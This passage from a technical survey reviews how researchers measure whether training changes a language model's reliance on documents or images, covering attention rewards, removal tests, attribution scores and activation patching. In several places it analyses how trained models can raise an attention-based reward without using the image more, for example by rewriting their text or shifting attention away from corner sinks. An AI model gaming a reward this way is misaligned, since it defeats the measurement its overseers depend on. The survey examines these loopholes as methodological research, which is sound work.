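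Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also report that the patches with crossings influenced the answer more than the average patch did, but only after training with their loss. Their evidence is the attention those patches received, which the loss had trained.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses an intervention to decide which attention to reward. During reinforcement learning, the method masks the relevant regions of the image and records how much the model's prediction changes at each token of its response. Tokens with large changes count as dependent on the image. A response earns the extra reward if its answer is correct and these tokens attend to the image more than twice as much as the rest:

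$$\frac{a_{\text{dependent}}}{a_{\text{other}}} > 2$$

Masking an input is a proper test of its influence, but the paper uses it only to select tokens for the reward and does not compare the effect of masking before and after training. A model can also pass the threshold by attending less to the image at the other tokens. If the image receives 0.10 of the attention at dependent tokens, lowering its share at the others from 0.06 to 0.04 raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.5.

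The attention reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 49.2% to 51.3%. One of these, DynaMath, has ten visual variants of each problem, and a model gets credit only if it solves all ten. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on DynaMath rose from 24.2% to 26.8%, which is some independent evidence that it used images better. In a smaller model, however, a heavier attention reward made accuracy less consistent across the variants than no attention reward did.

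A second check in *Faithful-MR1* is less convincing than it looks. A separate model judged what share of the facts correctly read from an image were then used in the response's reasoning. This share rose from 63.3% in the original model to 66.7% in the trained one. But the trained model also stated fewer of the relevant facts, 61.3% instead of 65.2%. Multiplying the two percentages shows that each model both stated and used about 41% of the relevant facts.

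*GRIT* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that attention can guide training. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even when it follows from a misread image. Tokens containing a misreading gave the image less attention, and spread it more widely, than other tokens did. The researchers therefore excluded tokens with this attention pattern from training when the response was correct. Accuracy on their benchmark of documents turned into images rose from 64.7% to 74.9%. Excluding random tokens instead lowered it to 62.4%, and excluding the tokens that the method normally keeps lowered it to 59.0%, so the attention pattern did identify tokens worth excluding. Adding a reward for strong, focused attention to the image brought accuracy to 77.7%.

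Cho and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answers by having another model compare each response with the document's original text. The score for reasoning that agrees with the text rose from 77.6% before training to 83.5% after. A model can't easily guess the figures in an unfamiliar table, so this is fair evidence that the trained model read the images more accurately. They did not report the score without the attention reward, so the reward's own contribution is unclear.

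### Changing the text to suit the attention

In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) rewarded a model for attending to the parts of an image that its reasoning mentioned. When the model described something in the image, a separate program located it, and the reward was higher if two chosen heads in layer 22 attended to that region. The model could increase its reward by moving its attention or by writing about regions it already attended to.

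This training mostly changed the model's writing. Responses shrank from 230 to 150 tokens and referred to larger regions. To remove the effect of the text, Berger and colleagues gave the same 200 pieces of reasoning to the models from before and after this training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention that went to the mentioned regions was 0.462 in both models. Averaged over all heads in layer 22, the share rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a small but statistically significant increase.

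The model can also raise its reward without paying more attention to the region. The reward divides the average attention inside the region by the highest attention anywhere in the image, which is usually on a sink in a corner. Suppose those figures are 0.002 and 0.02, for a score of 0.1. If the peak falls to 0.01 and the attention it loses goes to other patches outside the region, the score doubles. Attention in the two rewarded heads did move away from the corners, mainly to other parts of the border.

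The model averaged 64.3 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 after the same training without the attention reward. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre gave 63.4, so weakening the corner sinks is probably not the whole explanation. The study did not test whether the model relied more on the image. The benchmark closest to such a test is HallusionBench, which repeats some questions with altered images. The score there fell from 57.1 to 55.7, which is within the margin of error.

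## How do removal tests and attribution scores measure reliance on a source?

Researchers can test whether training made a model rely more on a document or an image by changing that source and comparing how the answers change for the checkpoints before and after training. They first have to decide whether to delete, blank or replace the source, because these tests measure different things and can disagree even about whether reliance went up or down.

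An invented example shows how. The table gives the probability of the model's original answer.

| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No document | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Document with a different answer | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Deleting the document lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.69 before training and by 0.41 after it. Replacing the document lowers it by 1.39 before and 2.20 after. Both tests are correct, because this model learned some of the facts during training and so needs the document less, but it also became more likely to follow a document that contradicts those facts. Replacement measures reliance as defined earlier. Deletion is the better test for deciding whether the document is still worth retrieving.

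### Deleting and blanking a source

Deleting a source removes both its content and the presence of a source, which matters because models react to the mere presence of text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues gave six models a passage along with questions the models could answer from memory. The models abandoned the remembered answer in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, adding irrelevant passages to the context lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 59%, nearly as much as changing key names in the context, which lowered it to 56%.

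A third condition, an irrelevant document of the same length, separates the effect of the document's content from the effect of having a document at all. Suppose the original answer has a log-probability of −0.2 with the right document, −1.5 with the irrelevant one and −0.9 with none. Deleting the right document then lowers the log-probability by 0.7. That difference combines a gain of 1.3 from the content with a loss of 0.6 from the presence of a document, and training could change either part.

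Blanking a source, for example with a black image or a row of placeholder tokens, keeps the length and layout of the input the same. But the model has probably seen few such inputs, so accuracy may drop just because the input is unfamiliar. Fine-tuning can make this worse. A model that has just trained on thousands of ordinary photographs may handle a black image badly, and the blanking test would then indicate more reliance on images even if the model uses their content no better than before.

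A gentler method is to add random noise to the vectors that represent the source's tokens. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) tested translation models this way, adding noise to either the source sentence or the part of the translation already written and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. Small amounts of noise keep the input close to normal, but a model's predictions may barely change with this noise even when they depend on what the sentence means.

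All these tests can miss a source that has a backup. If two retrieved passages contain the same fact, the model can lose either one and still answer correctly, so neither appears to matter. Deleting both would reveal the dependence. Serrano and Smith encountered the same problem with repeated sentences in 2019. A researcher who deletes one passage at a time could also misread training that adds a backup, for instance by teaching the model to use the second passage as well as the first. The measured effect of each passage would fall even though the model had become better at using both.

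### Replacements and false facts

A good replacement passage has the same length and style as the original and differs only in the fact that decides the answer. If the passage is about an invented person, the model has no memory of the fact, so the test measures only what the model takes from the passage.

The replacement also has to be complete. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that the software used to change names in an older test set, NQ-Swap, missed some mentions. A passage that names two different people as the answer is incoherent, and a model that gives the original name may still be following the passage. Goyal, Baek and colleagues instead wrote biographies in a fixed format so that simple code could change every mention.

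Many researchers use replacements that contradict a fact the model learned in training. These conflict tests measure whether the model's answer follows the passage or its memory when the two disagree. This is narrower than reliance in general, because a model may process a false statement, detect that it is false and reject it, but the same model might depend entirely on the passage for a fact that wasn't in its training data.

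Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, show how much the wording matters. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on false facts about athletes, capitals, companies and languages. The prompt contained either a single sentence, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, or a short passage with supporting details, such as a career in the NBA. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

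| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

With single sentences, the tuned versions followed the false claim 41 to 50 percentage points less often. With passages, the difference nearly disappeared in two of the three families. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduced the models' reliance only on short, unsupported claims.

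That may be right, but the test has a ceiling. A model that gives the false answer a probability of 0.99 before tuning and 0.6 after it has become much less likely to follow the passage, yet it counts as following both times. The share of passages that the Llama model did not follow nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.6%, although the share it followed fell by only three points. Using less persuasive passages or measuring the answers' log-probabilities would show whether the scepticism really vanishes. The tuned models also declined more often to give either answer. Gemma did so on no single-sentence prompts before tuning and on 48 of 870 after, so not all of the fall in context-following was a return to memory.

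Instructions can change the result as much as training does. In tests reported in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave exactly the answer in the context on 22.5% of questions that involved several false facts. A prompt designed to make models follow the context raised this to 57.3%. On FaithEval, a test set with conflicts in reasoning, the same prompt lowered the figure from 53.1% to 15.1%. Results also depend on the kind of task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts greatly impaired performance on tasks that need a lot of knowledge but had little effect on those that need little. A change in reliance is therefore more convincing if it appears across several prompts and kinds of task.

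### Reliance that rises and then falls

Goyal and colleagues used conflict tests to track reliance throughout instruction tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on general instruction datasets for up to two passes through the data. They periodically tested the models on the altered biographies, on invented world events, and on instructions to finish a famous quotation with the wrong word. The score was the share of outputs that contained the answer supported by the prompt.

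In Llama-2-7B, the average score rose from about 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%. Performance on ordinary benchmarks kept improving long after the score began to fall. On the invented events, the score climbed from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. The same rise and fall appeared across the three models and three instruction datasets. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints of Llama-2-7B would have reported a small increase in reliance and missed the rise to 60% and the fall that followed.

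The score doesn't subtract the models' performance with the true context, so some of the early rise may come from the models learning to answer questions in the expected form. That can't easily explain the later fall, because the models were still improving on other tasks.

To find the cause, the researchers changed the training data. They first removed the examples that mentioned countries or capitals, about 5% of the Alpaca dataset. Reliance on the context still fell on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorising the facts it was later tested on. It also fell when they trained only on examples with a context. But it barely fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context. The same filter worked on SQuAD.

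This suggests that the fall came from examples in which the context repeated what the model had already learned. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples that need the context, so training increases its use of the context. Once it has learned those examples, it can still improve on the others by relying on memorized facts. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer transformer. Wang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation and found that examples that depend on the context are rare in common instruction datasets, although they used attention to identify those examples. However, the filtered data also improved benchmark scores less, so the models may have changed less overall.

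Attention to the context, averaged over all layers of Llama-2-7B, also rose and then fell, matching the direction of the separately measured change in reliance. The researchers explicitly make no causal claim from this, because in a deep network the question's tokens already carry information from the context. They also tried training only the query and key matrices, which set the attention weights. This improved the score on invented events but not on biographies or quotations.

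Later studies support the fall more strongly than the full curve. In newer models, the single-sentence results from Pandere and colleagues agree with the fall, but they compare only finished models. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B on tasks with supplied passages and then on instructions without passages. In the second stage, the score for how well the passages supported its answers and summaries fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer responses don't fully explain the drop, since short ones also scored much lower. But this score measures agreement between the response and the passage, so a model that answers from memory can score well if the passage happens to agree.

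Training can also raise reliance on a source. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) found that DPO on conflicting evidence can raise it a great deal. With reinforcement learning, the direction of the change can depend on what the starting model already does. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied this in small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026). In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Because the researchers wrote all the training puzzles, they knew exactly how strongly the model should expect the key to work and how much each failure should lower that expectation.

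For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the model put 22% of its probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 10% and 77%. The second failure now raised the probability by 67 percentage points instead of 34, so the model's choice depended more on what it had observed. But when the original games showed a timely switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. These are toy models, but the result is a good reason to doubt any general claim that reinforcement learning makes models more, or less, responsive to evidence.

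### Gradients as estimates of influence

Removal tests need a separate run for everything a researcher removes, which becomes expensive when the question is which of a document's 500 words mattered. Attribution scores try to estimate the influence of every word at once. The simplest is gradient times input:

$$g_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $f$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer. The gradient is the rate at which $f$ changes as $x_i$ changes. Multiplying the vector by the gradient estimates how much $f$ would change if the vector shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant throughout.

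An attribution score usually doesn't match the effect of removing the source, which causes trouble when training makes a model more confident. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and a document adds 5 logits to the right one. Removing the document would lower that answer's log-probability by 0.69, taking it from nearly certain to an even chance. Gradient times input gives the document a score of only 0.033, because a small change in the logits barely affects the log-probability when the model is already so confident. If training raises the 5 logits to 8, the score falls by more than nine tenths, to 0.0027, even though removing the document would still lower the log-probability by 0.69.

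Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline input $x'$ and averaging the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the baseline is the same prompt with a replacement document of equal length, only the document's tokens receive scores, and their sum is exactly that example's contribution to $R$. Running the model once on each prompt would give the same total. Integrated gradients also divide that total among the tokens, but the division is much less certain.

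*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. If you use only a feature's score from a complete and linear method to predict how the model would respond to a small change in that feature, you can do no better than guess.

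For example, let $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, where $x$ is the only feature, the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so the feature's score is 1 in both cases. Yet increasing the input slightly raises $f$ and lowers $h$. The theorem shows that models like this exist, not that trained language models are usually like this. Still, scores should be checked by changing the input, because a sentence could have the same score in two checkpoints that respond to an edit in opposite ways.

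Redundant sources are also hard to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can use the features differently. If two passages nearly always contain the same facts, one fine-tuning run may learn to use the first and another the second. So when a passage ranks higher after training, the change may be due to chance.

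### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes another approach. It starts with the model's output and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the numbers that produced it. For an ordinary linear layer, the relevance $r_i$ of input $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, r_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to output $j$. An input that supplied 30% of an output receives 30% of its relevance. (In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero.) The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the input words add up to the model's output.

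Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two. An older method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that splitting the relevance equally can make the scores depend on the order of the calculation. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4. The table compares the two possible orders with the other methods.

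| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the number is set to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Relevance, multiplying 2 × 3 first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, multiplying 3 × 4 first | 12 | 6 | 6 |

All five rows describe the same function. You and colleagues then compared the methods with leave-one-out scores in BERT models that classified film reviews. They hid one word at a time and correlated the resulting changes with each method's scores.

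| Method | Correlation, single sentences (SST) | Correlation, full reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP agreed best with leave-one-out on the single sentences, although it ignores how the model computed its attention weights. No method agreed nearly well enough to replace the removal test, but some of the disagreement probably arises because leave-one-out misses words when other words can take their place. The researchers also removed many words one after another, starting with either the most or the least relevant. A good ranking should produce a large difference between the two orders. On full reviews, the difference was 6.75 for CP-LRP and only 3.14 for leave-one-out. Long reviews are repetitive, so the effect of hiding one word doesn't reliably predict the effect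 of hiding fifty.

Relevance scores were also used in an early attempt to measure directly how training changes what a model uses. A translation model chooses each word using two sources, the original sentence and the part of the translation it has already written. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used relevance propagation to measure how much each source contributes. They compared models trained with different objectives and amounts of data, and tracked the contributions during training. Models trained on more data relied more on the original sentence and concentrated on fewer of its words. Training went through several distinct stages rather than moving steadily in one direction.

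This was a better approach to the question than comparing attention, because relevance also accounts for the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. The models' shared architecture also makes the problem with the order of calculation less serious. But relative contributions have the same weakness as attention weights, because one source's share can rise when the other's falls. Relevance agrees only loosely with removal in BERT, so changing the original sentence would be a necessary check.

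### Learning how much each head's attention is worth

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, returned to removal but made it more efficient. Their method estimates how much each sentence of a context contributed to a response that the model has already written. It works in four steps:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate how probable the original response is with the sentences that remain, and convert that probability to a logit.
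3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

The formula is called a surrogate because it stands in for the much more complicated model. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most coefficients to zero. This works because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences.

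Random removal handles backup sentences better than leave-one-out does. The invented table below compares a case where either of two sentences is enough to support a response with one where the response needs both.

| | Either sentence is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with both sentences | 4 | 4 |
| Logit with only one | 4 | 0 |
| Logit with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 4 |
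| Surrogate score of each (ordinary least squares) | 2 | 2 |

When a model can use either of two sentences alone, leave-one-out wrongly scores both as unimportant, while the surrogate gives both credit. However, the surrogate's scores are the same when the model needs both sentences, so they would not change if training changed the model from needing both to being able to use either.

To test attribution scores, the researchers used the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They removed new random selections of sentences and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones:

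$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\sum_i w_i v_i,\; f(v)\Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, $v_i$ is 1 if that sentence was kept and 0 if not, $f(v)$ is the probability of the response, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all the selections. An LDS of 1 means the scores put the effects of removal in exactly the right order.

ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on summaries and two kinds of question answering, even with only 32 removals. In a test where the cause was known, it ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. Attention averaged over all heads and layers did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. So a researcher can't tell from the weights alone whether averaged attention is good evidence about a particular model.

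Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging was the problem, since some heads retrieve relevant text and others do not. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$ in the model. The score of source $i$ is then

$$w_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and removed random parts of each input 32 times, or 64,000 runs in all. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the effects. After that, scoring a new response requires only its attention weights and no further removals.

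AT2 outperformed averaged attention and a gradient method on every model tested. It performed about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each example using many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. The coefficients worked nearly as well when learned from a general instruction dataset as from the task itself, so they evidently reflect a stable property of the heads.

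In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to images. They blocked the model's attention to random regions of an image and used the effects on its reasoning to learn a coefficient for each attention head. The table gives the average LDS over five kinds of task.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
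| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Random scores do better than zero here, probably because they are all positive, which correctly predicts that blocking more of the image does more damage. Averaged attention is only about 0.1 better than random. The same attention weights, with a learned coefficient for each head, match AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the computing time.

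This is the best case for using attention as evidence. Attention weights contain a good deal of information about what a model uses, and a simple weighted sum can extract it. But the information became usable only after thousands of removal tests had shown which heads to trust.

Those tests apply to only one model, and fine-tuning can change how much a head's attention affects the output. In version A of the earlier example, coefficients fitted before training would predict that the document's influence had doubled, when it had not changed. Researchers therefore have to refit the coefficients for the fine-tuned model and check them on new removals.

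A high LDS on the fine-tuned model is not enough to justify keeping the old coefficients. If training halved the effect of every head's attention, every source would matter half as much, but the old scores would still rank the sources correctly and the LDS would stay high. Refitting the coefficients doesn't solve this, because AT2 fits them to maximise a correlation, which leaves their overall size arbitrary. To put scores from two checkpoints on a common scale, someone has to compare them with the measured effects of changing the source.

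## What do interventions inside one model add?

Replacing a document shows how much an answer depends on it, but not how the document's content reaches the answer. The content may go straight to the answer token or pass through the question's tokens first. Two checkpoints can rely on a document equally but use different routes, and attention from the answer token to the document would be a good sign of use only in the checkpoint with the direct route. To find the route, researchers change something inside the model while it is running and observe the output. They can also change the attention weights alone, which no input test can do.

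### Ablating a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

The choice can change the result a lot. In an invented example, a head adds 3 logits to the answer "Paris" when the document says Paris and 1 logit when it says Rome. The test documents are split evenly between the two, so the head adds 2 logits on average. The table shows the result each method would give on a document that says Paris.

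| Method | Logits added after ablation | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, from a document that says Rome | 1 | 2 |

The head contributes 2 logits to reliance, which is the difference the document's content makes. Only resampling measures this difference, because zero ablation also counts the 1 logit that the head adds regardless of the document's content. In version C of the earlier example, the head responded only to the presence of a document, so zero ablation would make it look important, while resampling from another document would show no effect.

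Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Instead of setting an activation to zero, they generally recommend replacing it with one from a second, carefully chosen prompt, which also keeps the model closer to its normal states.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout cuts a connection between tokens instead of a whole component. Geva, Bastings and colleagues used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They set the matching scores between the last token and chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gave those tokens a weight of zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48, and five in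 GPT-J, which has 28.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers. Information about which fact is needed therefore seems to reach the last token before the fact itself does. An attention map might have suggested this order but couldn't have shown that the answer depended on it.

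A knockout removes the blocked source's contribution and also raises the head's other weights, so the measured effect combines both changes. If a head gives a document half of its attention, blocking the document doubles the weight on everything else. The model may still use the source even when the effect is small, because an earlier layer may have copied its content to other tokens. Blocking every later token from attending to the document in every layer would prevent this, but that is nearly the same as deleting the document.

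The routes that facts take also differ between models. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward networks were the main source of the facts added to the subject's last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the output of whole modules and found that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contributed more at that token.

### Restoring and corrupting activations

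Activation patching, which Konda used on the number-theory transformer, copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose one version of a document says that a company is based in Paris and another says Rome. In the usual terms, the first is the clean input and the second the corrupted one. The experiment has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
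3. Run it on the corrupted input again, with one activation replaced by its clean value.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the result with the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

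If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

Recovery is the share of the answer's movement, after the document is changed, that one component brings back. Its denominator is the full movement, which is the result of an input test. Recovery can mislead when researchers compare checkpoints, because training can change the denominator. If training doubles the denominator from 8 to 16 logits and a head's recovery falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the head restores 4 logits both times. Researchers should report the logits as well as the share.

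Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If two heads both copy the company's city and either is enough for the right answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one doesn't change the answer because the other still works. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

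Restoring one component can also be sufficient to recover an answer even when the model needs other components too. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted, yet corrupting the head shows that it is necessary. For the same reason as with the neuron, restoring the answer token's vector in the last layer always restores the answer, but this doesn't show how the information got there.

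Patching finds only components that process the difference between the two inputs. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel's country and the other is about Joe Biden's, patching can find the components that distinguish the two leaders but not those that determine that the answer should be a country. This is another reason to use a replacement document that differs from the original in a single fact.

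### Paths and gradients

An ordinary patch affects every later component. Path patching lets the change reach only one of them, which separates direct from indirect effects. For example, a researcher could give the question tokens the activations they would have had with the Rome document, while the answer token still attends directly to the Paris document. If the answer moves towards Rome, the fact reaches it through the question tokens.

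Testing every component this way is slow. A model with hundreds of heads needs hundreds of patched runs for each pair of inputs, even before anyone looks at paths. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a_{\text{source}}$ is the activation copied in, $a_{\text{original}}$ is the activation it replaces, and the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch. Computing this takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

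Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion to the patch, but attention often doesn't behave that way. Suppose a head gives one token 0.999 of its attention and a patch lowers that token's matching score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall to about 0.99, but it falls to 0.04. Attribution patching is useful for narrowing down a long list of components, but researchers should then run the full patch on those that remain.

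### How the corruption and the metric affect the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds large random noise to the vectors of the important words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". When they restored feed-forward activations in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With swapped words, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high.

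Noise probably disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda examined GPT-2 small on the task that Chhabra and colleagues used, with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The name mover heads, which promote the recipient's name ("Mary"), normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49).

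The choice of metric also affects which components an intervention identifies. A probability can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss components that work against the right answer. After a swap, the average probability of the right name was 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. In that test, measuring probability identified only one of the two known negative name movers, while measuring the logit difference identified both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference.

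Even that combination detected only one of the three name movers when they swapped the second mention of the giver's name. When they corrupted the other two names instead, almost every method detected all three. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In the Paris and Rome example, a patch that ruined the model's knowledge of both cities and left the two logits equal would score a recovery of 0.5. Checking each answer's probability separately would reveal the problem.

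### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one component, others may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. They expected each ablation to weaken the answer by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers would lose information as well. The effect was usually smaller. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, so the compensation didn't come from training with parts missing.

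Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

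Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalization and doesn't depend on other components responding. Before computing logits, the model divides the running vector by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else ends up slightly larger. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and ablation makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Zero ablation was especially prone to this. For one head in Pythia-160M, it enlarged the rest on every token where the head mattered most, while resample ablation did so on about 91% of them.

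Heads that oppose the name movers explain another part of the self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating GPT-2 small's name movers to two negative heads, which suppress the recipient's name less when the name movers stop promoting it.

Self-repair could distort a comparison of checkpoints, because Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning can strengthen opposing heads. If a head contributes 2 logits before training and 4 after it, but self-repair makes up 30% of the loss before and 65% after, ablating the head causes a loss of 1.4 logits both times. Measuring the head's direct contribution as well would reveal its growth. Self-repair is usually incomplete, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues, which leaves an important component visible in most cases.

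### Patching only part of an activation

A vector holds many pieces of information, so researchers often try to patch only the part that represents one of them, such as a single direction. They can choose the direction by training it to have the largest effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

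The simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit affects the output, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second, which could have an effect, is always zero.

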